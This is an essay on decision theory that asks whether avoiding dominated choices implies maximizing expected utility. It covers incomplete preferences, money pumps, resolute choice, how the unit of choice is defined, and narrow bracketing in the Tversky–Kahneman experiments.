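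Refusing is undominated, because any number she names loses in one state of the world. But it doesn't maximize expected utility for any prior. Suppose that winning is better than refusing by W and losing is worse by L, and let p be the probability that the hidden number is n. Naming n instead of refusing has an expected gain of

(1 − p) × W − p × L = W − p × (W + L).

This is positive whenever p is less than W/(W + L). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some numbers must have a probability below that threshold. Naming one of those numbers is better than refusing. This holds even if winning means a cookie and losing means death, as long as death is only finitely bad.

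The counterexample disappears with finitely many numbers. If there are N equally likely numbers, refusing is optimal as long as L is at least (N − 1) × W. For ten numbers, that means losing is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. So for any finite N, some utility function that respects the order of the outcomes makes refusing the best choice.

The counterexample also depends on excluding randomized strategies. For any W and L, the player can choose an N larger than (W + L)/W and name one of the first N numbers at random. Whatever the hidden number is, her chance of losing is at most 1/N, so her expected gain is positive in every state. So for every candidate utility function, some mixture dominates refusing, although different functions may require different mixtures. The formal test from the previous section allows coin tosses, so a player who refuses fails it, as she should. The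 post's definition compares only the order of outcomes in each state and doesn't average over a coin toss.

A commenter on the post similarly objected that a player who turns down every bet she could conceivably lose is passing up free money. The author replied that a stricter standard that refers to the odds would assume what the theorem was supposed to prove, which is that the agent acts on probabilities at all. This reply is fair for the hidden number, which has no agreed odds, but less convincing for the player's own coin or die, whose odds are not in dispute.

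### Preferences with gaps

The theorems above also assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes. For this reason, one critic of the dominance argument denies that any theorem proves it, and gives an example of someone who can't compare two outcomes.

Suppose a woman must choose between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But a dollar may be far too little to change her mind. If she still has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar (A+), she has a preferential gap, which violates the completeness axiom. She will still choose one, perhaps arbitrarily, so her choice doesn't show that she was indifferent.

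One day she takes the album when she could have had the egg and a dollar. On another day she takes the egg when she could have had the album. A utility function that fits both choices and increases with money must satisfy

u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(B),

which is impossible. But on neither day did she take something that she liked less than what she turned down.

Whether she chose a dominated option depends on the standard used to judge her choices. Every candidate utility function either ranks the egg and the album or makes them equal, and relative to each function at least one of her choices was a mistake, so she fails the formal test. But her own preferences don't rank the two, and by those preferences she made no mistake. If dominance is relative to candidate utility functions, an agent who avoids dominated choices does have a utility function, at least for choices under certainty, where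 this is true by definition. If dominance is relative to preferences that may have gaps, an agent can avoid dominated choices without having a utility function.

Defenders of the claim can reply that these gaps will eventually cost her money. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences, which Johan Gustafsson later discussed in a 2022 book. Suppose the woman owns the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). She may make both swaps, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album or the album to A−. She would then have A− when she could have kept the egg, which she prefers.

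Her preferences allow her to make both swaps but don't require it. The critic therefore proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg for the album, she must keep it. She doesn't prefer A− to the album, so keeping the album goes against none of her preferences.

The critic argues that the rule never forces her to take an option she likes less than another available one, if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what she will be offered, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down A to reach a choice between B and C, and she prefers B to C. The rule would force her to take C only if B were worse than A. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and taken A, so she would never have reached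 this choice.

The rule makes her choices depend on her history. Suppose she can choose between A− and B. If she turned down A to get here, she has to take B. If instead she turned down B+, the album with a dollar, she has to take A−. The first history requires u(B) ≥ u(A), because A was available and she ended up with B. The second requires u(A−) ≥ u(B+). If more money is better, we get

u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A−) ≥ u(B+) > u(B),

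which is again impossible. An observer who saw only one of these histories could easily find a utility function that fits it, for example one that ranks the album highest. The observer needs to see both histories to rule out every function of this kind, and has to leave what she turned down out of the description of the outcome.

In a later formal treatment of the same idea, the agent chooses among whole plans. It rules out plans that are worse than others by its own preferences, then acts in line with one of those that remain. The author proves that such an agent avoids dominated strategies in decision trees of any size, even if its preferences are incomplete. The agent can still lose something if it is wrong about the tree, for example if it gave zero probability to an offer it later receives. But the author argues that an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same kinds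 of situation, so the loss results from the agent's beliefs rather than from gaps in its preferences.

Enough earlier refusals might leave the agent with no freedom, so that it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The author calls this trammelling and argues that it is bounded.

### Would an agent do better by filling the gaps?

Shah replied to the critic that the theorems are fine once completeness is stated as an assumption. This is a good defence of the theorems, and it makes clear that the two sides disagree about whether a capable agent would have complete preferences. The complete class theorem doesn't establish that it would, so defenders of the dominance argument need some other reason to expect this.

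Gustafsson's money pumps might provide this guarantee, since his book has an argument for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on whether the swaps of egg and album can establish it. To show that the gap in the woman's preferences is irrational, and not just that she needs to be careful, we have to assume that what she may reasonably choose now depends only on the options still ahead of her. Under this assumption, if she may choose A− over B when she has made no earlier choice, she may also choose A− after turning down A.

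Under this assumption, she can't use information that would save her a dollar. Some people still find the assumption natural, because the egg she gave up is gone and regretting it won't bring it back. An agent that can't remember what it turned down can't follow the critic's rule, unless it can commit itself to a plan in advance. But it is hard to see why rationality should require an agent with a reliable memory to ignore the past.

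In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps can often gain by committing in advance to act as if it had none. Suppose our collector will wake up with either a damaged egg or a damaged album, each with probability one half. Someone will then offer to swap a damaged egg for a perfect album, or a damaged album for a perfect egg. She has no preference between any egg and any album, so if she makes only swaps she prefers, she will refuse whichever offer she gets.

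She would do better to commit to accepting both offers. Whether she accepts or refuses both, she has an even chance of ending up with an egg and an even chance of ending up with an album, but if she accepts, whichever she gets will be in perfect condition. So the night before, refusing both is a dominated strategy, even though neither refusal goes against her preferences when the offer comes.

The argument shows that deciding one offer at a time can leave the collector worse off, but not that she needs complete preferences. According to the formal treatment, Wentworth and Lorell in effect assume a shortsighted agent, which looks one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If our collector compares whole plans instead, she will accept both swaps because she prefers perfect things to damaged ones. She doesn't need a view on whether eggs are better than albums, and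 if someone offers her a choice between a perfect egg and a perfect album the following week, she can still pick either.

Wentworth has also objected that small decision trees leave out most of the trades a real agent might be offered. He expects these counterexamples to matter much less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. The reply is that the formal results hold for trees of any size. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* similarly suspected that undominated strategies become approximately utility-maximizing as the world gets more complicated relative to the agent's preferences. Neither he nor the post's author could state this precisely enough to prove it, and the author doubted that it was true for every reasonable measure of complexity.

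The same commenter gave an example in which the critic's rule seems to work badly. A woman turns down her first suitor and likes all the later ones less. Following the rule, she turns them down too and stays single. If she can't compare being single with being married to any of them, her strategy is not dominated, but it may not have served her well. The critic could reply that the rule is only guaranteed to be harmless for someone who knows what offers are coming, and she didn't. If she had known, and had preferred the first suitor to everything that followed, she could have married him.

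This reply is correct, but it means the guarantee covers only rather special cases. The example also shows that avoiding dominated strategies can mean little. The more outcomes an agent can't compare, the fewer of its strategies are dominated, and an agent that couldn't compare any outcomes would never choose a dominated strategy.

### Is avoiding dominated options enough to be rational?

The economist Charles Manski thinks we should ask only that people avoid dominated options. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski 2008) considers an agent who has an objective, such as profit, and must choose without knowing the state of the world. The axioms of expected utility theory require her choice to be consistent with what she would choose from other menus. Manski sees no reason for her to care about this consistency, because she doesn't face those menus and wants only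 to do well in the choice she actually faces.

He therefore accepts only two prescriptions as binding on everyone. A decision maker should not choose a weakly dominated action, and if she uses known probabilities, she should not choose a stochastically dominated one. Maximizing expected utility is an acceptable way to choose among the remaining options, but in his view it has "no special status".

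One alternative he mentions is to maximize a quantile of the results, such as the median. Someone who maximizes the median takes a 55 per cent chance of $11 over a guaranteed $10, because the gamble has a median of $11. She also takes a 51 per cent chance of $10 over a 49 per cent chance of $11, because the medians are $10 and $0. Neither choice is stochastically dominated. But if $0 has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u($10) to be at most 0.55 × u($11), and the second requires it to be at least 0.96 × u($11). No utility function that increases with money fits both.

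Border's theorem implies that her choices form a dominated plan for some probabilities of facing the two menus, such as 40 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. Manski could reply that she should consider the whole plan if she actually faces this lottery over menus, and ignore it otherwise.

Manski applies the same reasoning to transitivity. A farmer has three fields. In the first she can plant corn or soy, in the second she can plant soy or nothing, and in the third she can plant corn or nothing. Corn earns 2 per field in one kind of season and loses 1 in the other. Soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns 0. Here are three of her eight possible plans, with the total profit in each season:

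| First field | Second field | Third field | Good season for corn | Good season for soy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Soy | Corn | 3 | 0 |
| Corn | Soy | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Soy | Soy | Corn | 0 | 3 |

The middle plan looks intransitive, since she chooses corn over soy, soy over nothing and nothing over corn, but none of the other seven plans dominates it. It guarantees a profit of 1, while every plan without such a cycle earns nothing or loses money in its worse season. Manski concludes that transitivity is optional unless dominance already ranks the options.

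His definition of dominance considers only single plans. The three plans in the table have the same payoffs as T, M and B did when the outcomes were $3, $1 and nothing. As before, someone who values every dollar equally would do better to toss a coin between the first and last plans. But a sufficiently cautious farmer would prefer the middle plan, and a utility function over total profit can represent her choice. So her behaviour is intransitive only if we judge it one field at a time, and it does not show that she has no utility function.

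Manski also rejects the usual money pump argument against intransitive preferences. In his example, Pandora starts with an apple and swaps fruit in a circle, much like the pizza eater, but she pays a penny for each of the three swaps and repeats the circle until she is broke. Manski agrees that this is stupid, but blames it on her failure to learn from the past or think about the future. If she knew what trades were coming, she would see them as a single choice, and paying three pennies to end up with the same apple is dominated by keeping it for free. The critic who defended the egg owner gave much the same answer.

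Manski's argument can't be used to derive a utility function from behaviour, because he assumes that the agent already has an objective that ranks all the outcomes. He argues only about what she should do when she doesn't know which outcome she will get.

He adds that someone who shared his view and thought that people aim to be rational would predict that they avoid dominated options, but not that they maximize expected utility. He doesn't test this prediction. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms behind expected utility in an experiment, on each subject separately. Since Allais, many theories of choice under risk have dropped independence but kept completeness, transitivity and respect for first-order stochastic dominance. But for the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from the axioms that these theories keep.

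## What counts as one choice, and how can the answer change the verdict?

Manski's farmer seemed to have circular tastes only when we looked at her three fields separately. Her behaviour stayed the same when we changed the choice unit. The verdict can change because dominance compares what an agent did with what it could have done instead, and the choice unit determines which alternatives we consider.

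One choice can be a single decision, such as what to plant in one field, or a bundle of decisions, such as what to plant in each of three fields. It can also be a whole plan or life, which covers everything the agent does or would do.

### Three pieces of fruit

Suppose a shopper passes three stalls, each giving away one piece of fruit. The first offers an apple or a banana, and she takes the apple. The second offers a banana or a cherry, and she takes the banana. The third offers a cherry or an apple, and she takes the cherry. She keeps all three.

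Suppose the tester treats each stall as a separate choice, describes the outcome as the kind of fruit she takes there, and admits only utility functions that rank the three fruits without ties. A function that fits must satisfy

u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple),

which is impossible. (If the tester allowed ties, a function that gave all fruit the same number would fit, as it did for the free pizza swaps.)

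Now suppose the tester treats the whole trip as one choice. The shopper had two options at each of three stalls, so she chose one of eight combinations:

| Stall 1 | Stall 2 | Stall 3 | Kinds of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Banana | Cherry | 3 |
| Apple | Banana | Apple | 2 |
| Apple | Cherry | Cherry | 2 |
| Apple | Cherry | Apple | 2 |
| Banana | Banana | Cherry | 2 |
| Banana | Banana | Apple | 2 |
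| Banana | Cherry | Cherry | 2 |
| Banana | Cherry | Apple | 3 |

If she likes variety, her choice makes sense. Suppose the first piece of any kind is worth 3 to her and a second piece of the same kind is worth 1. Her basket is then worth 9, and any basket with only two kinds of fruit is worth 7. So the same behaviour fails the test if each stall counts as a separate choice, but passes if the whole basket counts as one choice.

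Her three choices could still have failed the test as a bundle. Suppose that at each stall the fruit she took cost a penny and the other was free. By making the opposite choice at every stall, she would have had the same three fruits and three more pennies. Her combination of choices is therefore dominated under every utility function over baskets and money that increases with money, so a taste for variety can't justify it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a money pump with this structure. Someone who owns an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie swaps cherry for blueberry, blueberry for apple and apple for cherry, paying 10 cents each time. He ends up with the same three pies and 30 cents less.

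Regrouping choices can also turn a pass into a fail. The street vendor with two stalls made two choices that were each undominated but were dominated as a pair, and experimenters have found people who do the same.

### When does regrouping make no difference?

Under certainty, two assumptions ensure that the choice unit doesn't matter. Suppose an agent makes n decisions, picking a₁ from the first menu, a₂ from the second, and so on.

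- **Additive utility.** Each decision has its own fixed utility function, and the total is their sum: U(a₁, …, aₙ) = u₁(a₁) + … + uₙ(aₙ).
- **Fixed menus.** What the agent picks in one decision doesn't change what is available in another.

A combination then maximizes the total exactly when each pick maximizes the utility for its own decision. If every pick is the best on its menu, each term in the sum is as large as it can be, so no other combination has a larger total. If some pick isn't the best on its menu, the agent could replace it with a better one and leave the others alone, since the menus are fixed. That would raise the total, so the original combination didn't maximize it.

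A limited budget violates the assumption that menus are fixed. Suppose someone has $20 for the day. At lunch she can have a $5 sandwich (utility 3) or $15 fish (utility 5), and at dinner $5 soup (utility 2) or a $15 roast (utility 6). The fish is the better lunch, but it leaves her only enough for soup, for a total of 7. A sandwich and a roast would have given her 9.

The shopper's menus were fixed, so her taste for variety must break the additive assumption. We can check this by comparing two pairs of baskets. The first pair is apple-banana-cherry and banana-cherry-apple, and the second is apple-banana-apple and banana-cherry-cherry. Each pair includes both options at every stall exactly once, so if utility were additive, the two pairs would have the same total, even with a different utility function at each stall. But the baskets in the first pair are worth 9 each and those in the second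 are worth 7 each, so the totals are 18 and 14.

Allowing a different utility function at each stall would make the test of single decisions useless, because we could always say that whatever she took was her favourite there. To find a cycle in her choices, the tester has to use the same function over fruit at all three stalls.

Additive utility is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. The proof works as long as the best pick in each decision doesn't depend on the other picks, and improving any one pick always improves the whole. The book chapter *Separability* explains a closely related idea with baskets of groceries. If cereal is separable from the dairy, meat and produce, we can rank the cereals once and the ranking will hold whatever else is in the basket. The shopper's fruit isn't separable. She prefers the cherry at the third stall if she already has an apple and a banana, but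 she would prefer the apple if she had a banana and a cherry.

The result also requires a finite number of decisions. In a puzzle that Hedden takes from Frank Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time, ever faster, so that the offers come to an end. If you eat infinitely many slices, you go to Hell; otherwise, you go to Heaven. You care most about avoiding Hell, and after that you want as much apple as possible. One slice can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so eating each slice dominates refusing it. But if you eat every slice, you go to Hell. Treating the whole series as one choice doesn't help much, because you could improve on any finite number of slices by eating one more. Every plan is dominated, so you fail the test whatever you do.

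Under uncertainty, an agent who maximizes expected utility with the same probabilities throughout still gets the same verdict whether we count each decision or the whole bundle as one choice, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An agent who only avoids dominated options in each decision can still end up with a dominated bundle, as the vendor did with his two stalls, even though his profits were additive and his menus were fixed.

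### Packages of trades

The additive assumption is also at issue in an old dispute about betting. Suppose a woman thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day is also 60 per cent likely. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both takes $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and many conclude that her degrees of belief are irrational.

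In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone can find each of several trades acceptable but not the whole package. Once the woman has the first ticket, she can see that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and turn it down. The owner of the pies can refuse the last swap for the same reason. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces the objection to Schick and to an earlier article by Henry Kyburg, but maintains that the Dutch book argument is worth more than most of its critics think.

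Schick is right that we can't assume someone would make a whole series of trades because they say they would accept each one. This matters if a tester asks people which trades they would accept and then predicts that they will lose money, but it matters less once they have made every trade, because they have then chosen the whole package.

Additivity is also more plausible for some goods than for others. A second apple may well be worth less than the first, but there is less reason to think that owning one ticket makes a dollar on a dry day less valuable. If the woman refuses the second ticket, she seems to be correcting for her two probabilities adding up to more than 1.

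### A whole life as a single choice

If the tester treats an agent's whole life as one choice, there is only one observation. Under certainty, that observation is the life the agent chose from those available. The agent fails the test only if every admissible utility function ranks some other available life higher.

With several observations, an agent can also fail because its choices conflict with each other. The shopper's choices at the three stalls imposed three inequalities, and no function could satisfy all three. A single observation can conflict only with what the tester assumed about the agent's wants when choosing the admissible class.

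The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through him and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. But the highest settings would leave him in agony, so he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000 with $10 million.

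Unlike the shopper's cycle, his remains when we treat the whole series as one choice, because his preferences about where to stop for good go in a circle. But he can stop only once. If he stops at setting 300, a utility function that peaks at 300 fits his behavior perfectly, and an observer would never find out that he had no consistent ranking.

An agent can still fail the test when its whole life counts as one choice. Alice fails if every admissible utility function increases with apples and ignores the pleasure of bartering, because she could have refused every trade and had three more apples. But the tester has to know which other lives were available to her, which is much harder than seeing what was on a fruit stall.

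An observer testing a whole plan has to infer even more, because a plan also covers situations that never arose. In a game of chess, for example, we see only the moves the player made in the positions that came up.

### Evaluating each decision when it arises

The economist Peter Hammond defends judging behaviour at each decision node, a point in a decision tree where the agent has to act. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he objects to the usual practice of collapsing a series of decisions into a single choice of plan, because people can usually change their minds later. Someone at a node can choose only among the options that remain, so Hammond requires her to act as she would if the tree began there. He regards this condition as almost tautological.

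Hammond attaches outcomes to the ends of the decision tree, and they include anything relevant that happened along the way. When the shopper reaches the third stall, she is therefore choosing between a basket with all three fruits and a basket with two apples and a banana, rather than between individual pieces of fruit. Her choices don't form a cycle when described this way.

Hammond adds that the structure of the tree shouldn't matter. If two trees offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should end up with the same ones in both.

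In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais puzzle, someone who prefers the certain $1 million has to take it if the coin lands tails, because she must choose there as if the tree began at that point. Viewed from before the toss, this means choosing a 50 per cent chance of $1 million over a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. If we offer her these two gambles directly, she has the same options, so she has to make the same choice. The usual Allais choices violate this requirement, which is an instance of the independence axiom.

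Hammond proves that if an agent meets his conditions in every finite tree, its choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence. If the agent also meets a continuity condition, it maximizes expected utility. Conversely, an agent that chooses by any such ranking meets Hammond's conditions. It also makes the same choices whether it evaluates nodes or plans, so we don't have to decide which of the two counts as one choice.

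The proof also excludes gaps in preferences, partly because of how it defines preference. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) asks which of two outcomes the agent would have reason to regret choosing over the other. If the agent would have no reason to regret either choice, he counts the agent as indifferent. The woman with the Fabergé egg would be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, but she would prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences would therefore be complete by definition, but not transitive.

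Hammond's best argument for ignoring the decision tree's structure is an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, because raising the price to $2,228.41 seems trifling. He then realizes that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and concludes that he was making a mistake. The car and radio cost the same in total whether he considers them together or separately, so it is hard to see why the grouping should affect what he buys.

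Changing the tree isn't always harmless, however. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen breaks Hammond's argument into separate conditions. His chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) finds that Hammond's principle combines a rule for judging plans chosen in advance with the claim that the tree's structure is irrelevant. Someone who makes the Allais choices can reject one of Hammond's conditions and keep the others. For example, she might accept that she will want the certain $1 million after the toss, and plan for this beforehand. She would then choose differently before the toss than after it, and she may have a good reason to, since she can be sure of sticking to her choice only if she acts before the toss.

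### Keeping to a plan

McClennen himself would let her keep to her plan. His alternative is resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out, even if she would choose differently at a later node considered by itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a resolute person would pay the first penny to move the switch but not the second to move it back. In *Connections* (put online in 2012), another chapter of the book, McClennen presents this as a solution for people who evaluate gambles in ways that conflict with expected utility theory.

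Resolute choice also helps with preferential gaps. The philosopher John Broome discusses Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose Abraham can't compare obeying God with saving Isaac. He might reasonably set out for the mountain, and then just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But this would be worse than never having left, because he would already have damaged his son's trust in him. If Abraham evaluates whole plans, he can rule out this one from the start while remaining free to choose either of the other two. (The critic's rule for the egg owner works in much the same way.)

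Hammond objects that an earlier plan gives the person no reason to follow it once she reaches the node, unless she values keeping a resolution in itself. If she does, we should include keeping it in the description of the outcome, and she then has a reason at the node to follow the plan.

McClennen's partial answer, according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, is to require that a plan be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. The defence is that coordinating over time saves resources that the agent values at both times.

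The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a useful test case, a Russian nobleman. In Hedden's version, the nobleman is a 20-year-old leftist who will inherit $100,000 at 60, by which time he expects to be a rightist. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would prefer a plan to make neither gift over making both. But at each age he wants to make the gift he can make then, whether or not he makes the other, so at 60 he would do better by his own standards if he broke the plan.

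The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn raises a different objection in *Strategic Rationality*. He calls it naive to choose a whole course of action in advance unless something forces you to, because only the first act has to be chosen now and you may be in a better position to choose the rest later. A plan can respond to new information, but people also forget things, acquire tastes and become addicted. Spohn suggests that an agent should judge which of its possible future points of view would be better or worse than its present one, and guard against the worse ones, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A planner would therefore have reason to restrict the choices of its worse future selves and leave the others free to choose.

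### What can an agent decide right now?

Hedden thinks that only decisions can be rational or irrational, and that an agent's options at any moment are the decisions it can make at that moment. He points out that we can calculate the expected utility of any proposition, even that somebody cured cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high expected utility, but nobody can choose to bring it about, so we need a separate account of what an agent's options are.

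In Hedden's main example, a hiker called Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she doubts that she can. Hedden argues that fording the creek isn't one of her options, because she isn't in a position to know that she ought to do it, and it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. The expected utility of fording the creek is also calculated on the assumption that she gets across, so it leaves out the risk that she will try and fail.

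He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Deciding to ford the creek can meet these conditions, but fording it can't. Mullen (2018) defends a similar account, in which an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make.

On this view, a sequence of actions is not an option, although a decision to perform the sequence may be. If the young nobleman believes he would carry out whatever he decides, he ought to decide to give to the left now and not to the right later, and it would be a mistake to merely sign the contract and leave the rest for later. But if he can't bind his older self, signing may be his best decision now, and giving to the right may be his best decision at 60. The combined result is bad by the standards he holds at either age,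 but Hedden compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each act rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been.

This gives us a reason to choose one unit over another that doesn't depend on how finely we divide actions. It also blocks the argument that the owner of the three pies must be irrational because his swaps cost him 30 cents. But it doesn't give him a utility function. His three decisions still form a cycle of tastes, so if each decision counts as one choice, no single utility function fits all three. An agent can fail this test even if the tester finds no moment at which the agent decided badly.

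One critic argues that Hedden's conditions can't all hold. Suppose Jane has a device in her brain, unknown to her, that would stop her if she were about to decide to ford the creek. She has the same beliefs and desires as someone without the device, but can't make the same decision. A device like this could exist for any decision. So if two agents in the same state of mind must have the same options, and must be able to take them, then nobody has any options. The critic would keep the requirement that agents be able to take their options, and drop the requirement that options depend only on the agent's state of mind.

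Hedden's account is also hard for an observer to apply, because a record of behaviour doesn't include an agent's decisions or their beliefs about whether they will carry those decisions out. Two noblemen could make the same gifts even if only one of them decided badly.

### Describing actions in full detail

Moral philosophers have run into the same problem. In the 1960s, Lars Bergström pointed out that a utilitarian who tells us to do whatever has the best consequences needs to say which acts count as the alternatives, since an act may be the best in one set of alternatives but not in another.

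In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks a professor to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. He knows that if he accepted, he would never write it. He should therefore decline if his options are only to accept or decline, but if his options are complete courses of action, the best one begins with accepting.

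A natural solution is to describe the options as specifically as possible. Hedden quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who treated an agent's options as the most detailed specifications of its present action that it can control. This gives us a principled place to stop dividing options. We can then judge a coarser action, such as accepting, by whether the best detailed option includes it.

The difficulty is deciding how far into the future the details should go. In *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore argues that an agent's options are the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by it at the time. Roughly, these are the ones it would perform if it now had some set of attitudes that it is capable of having. If the professor could form a resolution today that would lead him to write the review, then accepting and writing it is one of his options. If no resolution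 would be strong enough, the combination isn't an option, and he should decline. So a course of action can count as one choice for a disciplined person and several for a procrastinator, which seems right. But to tell which kind of person he is, we need to know what would happen if he formed a resolution that he may never form.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage considered the largest possible unit of choice, in which a person makes one decision in a lifetime by choosing a policy for every situation that might arise. He called the setting for this decision the grand world. Ideally, people would decide this way, because anything left out might matter, but he thought the task was far beyond human ability. Real decisions therefore take place in small worlds, which ignore most distinctions and treat many outcomes as final even though they have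 further consequences.

Chess shows why this is necessary. Hammond notes that each player provably has an optimal strategy, but that it is inconceivable anyone could find it. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) describes how an agent can instead cut the decision tree short and assign each cut point a number for how good it judges the rest of the tree to be. Recent chess programs rely on such evaluations.

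The verdict from a small world is reliable only if these numbers reflect what lies outside it. We could treat the shopper's third stall as a small world if we gave the cherry a high number because she already has an apple and a banana. Our mistake was giving the cherry the same number on every occasion. But to know the right number, we must already have thought about the rest of the basket. Savage had no general method for setting the boundaries of a small world, and left that to judgment and experience.

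### How arbitrary is the choice unit?

The definition of dominance doesn't specify a unit, so a tester can apply it to single decisions, bundles of decisions or whole lives without making a formal mistake. This freedom doesn't undermine a test of whether the agent maximizes utility if the agent's utility is additive and its menus are fixed, or if the agent meets Hammond's conditions. But these are facts about the agent's preferences, which the tester was using the test to learn about.

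When the choice of unit does affect the verdict, we can often gather more evidence. For example, suppose that before the shopper reaches the third stall, we replace the apple in her basket with a cherry. She will now take an apple if she wants variety, or another cherry if she just likes cherries better than apples. Her original three choices fit both explanations, but this one will fit only one. It would also help to know whether she expected the third stall when she was at the first. If she didn't, she wasn't choosing among eight combinations, though she might still have chosen the cherry because of what was already in her basket.

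The relevant facts include what the agent expects and remembers, whether it can commit itself in advance, and whether the results of its choices affect each other's value. Some of these facts would show up in further choices, while others concern what the agent was thinking or what it would have done. The facts can rule out some units as descriptions of what the agent was choosing between, but they may still leave more than one. The nobleman's contract is a complete decision at 20 and also half of a pattern he would reject at both 20 and 60. Even if we knew everything about his beliefs and self-control, Hedden and McClennen would still disagree about which to judge, because they disagree about whether rationality applies to a person at a moment or over time.

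## Do people choose dominated combinations when they take decisions one at a time?

The shopper's fruit failed the test stall by stall and passed as a basket. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem in which most people's choices do the opposite. They asked people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time, and to look at both before answering:

- **Gains.** Choose between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing.
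- **Losses.** Choose between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing.

Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and 73 per cent did both. But here is what A and D add up to, compared with the opposite choices:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

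B and C offers the same chances as A and D with $10 more in each case, so it first-order stochastically dominates A and D. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, report that everyone chose B and C when Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two combined gambles directly. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, report that even with small real stakes, 60 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects chose A and D when the gambles were split into two decisions.

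### A utility function that fits each choice but not the pair

Neither choice is strange by itself. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the amount for a gain, and minus the square root of the amount for a loss. Her expected utilities are then

A: √240 ≈ 15.5, B: 0.25 × √1,000 ≈ 7.9

C: −√750 ≈ −27.4, D: −0.75 × √1,000 ≈ −23.7

so she chooses A and D. This function makes her cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss, which is the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts.

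If each decision counts as one choice, she passes the test, because a function that increases with money fits both. If the pair counts as one choice and the outcome is the total amount of money, she fails, because every increasing function satisfies

0.25 × u(250) + 0.75 × u(−750) > 0.25 × u(240) + 0.75 × u(−760).

This includes her own square-root function. Applied to the totals, it gives B and C an expected utility of about −16.6, and A and D about −16.8. So she could have avoided the mistake by adding up the amounts before evaluating them, without changing her attitude to gains and losses.

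Economists call her method narrow bracketing, which means evaluating decisions one at a time. Someone who brackets broadly evaluates every combination of them together.

### How general is the problem?

Tversky and Kahneman's problem seems to depend on people treating losses differently from gains. Rabin and Weizsäcker, whose paper appeared in 2009, proved that it doesn't. Suppose a narrow bracketer faces only gains, and her utility is the square root of whatever she gains from the decision in front of her. We make her two offers:

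- $26 for certain, or a coin toss for $0 or $100. She takes the $26, because √26 ≈ 5.1 and the toss has an expected utility of 5.
- $348 for certain, or a separate coin toss for $300 or $400. She takes the toss, though only just, because its expected utility is 18.66 and √348 ≈ 18.65.

She ends up with an even chance of $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $348 or $448, which is $22 more either way.

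The two tosses carry the same risk, since the higher one is the lower one with $300 added to both outcomes. But she gave up $24 of expected value to avoid the lower toss, and then took the higher toss when she could have avoided it by giving up only $2. A person's risk premium for a gamble is the most expected value she would give up to avoid it. Hers is $25 for the lower toss and about $1.80 for the higher one.

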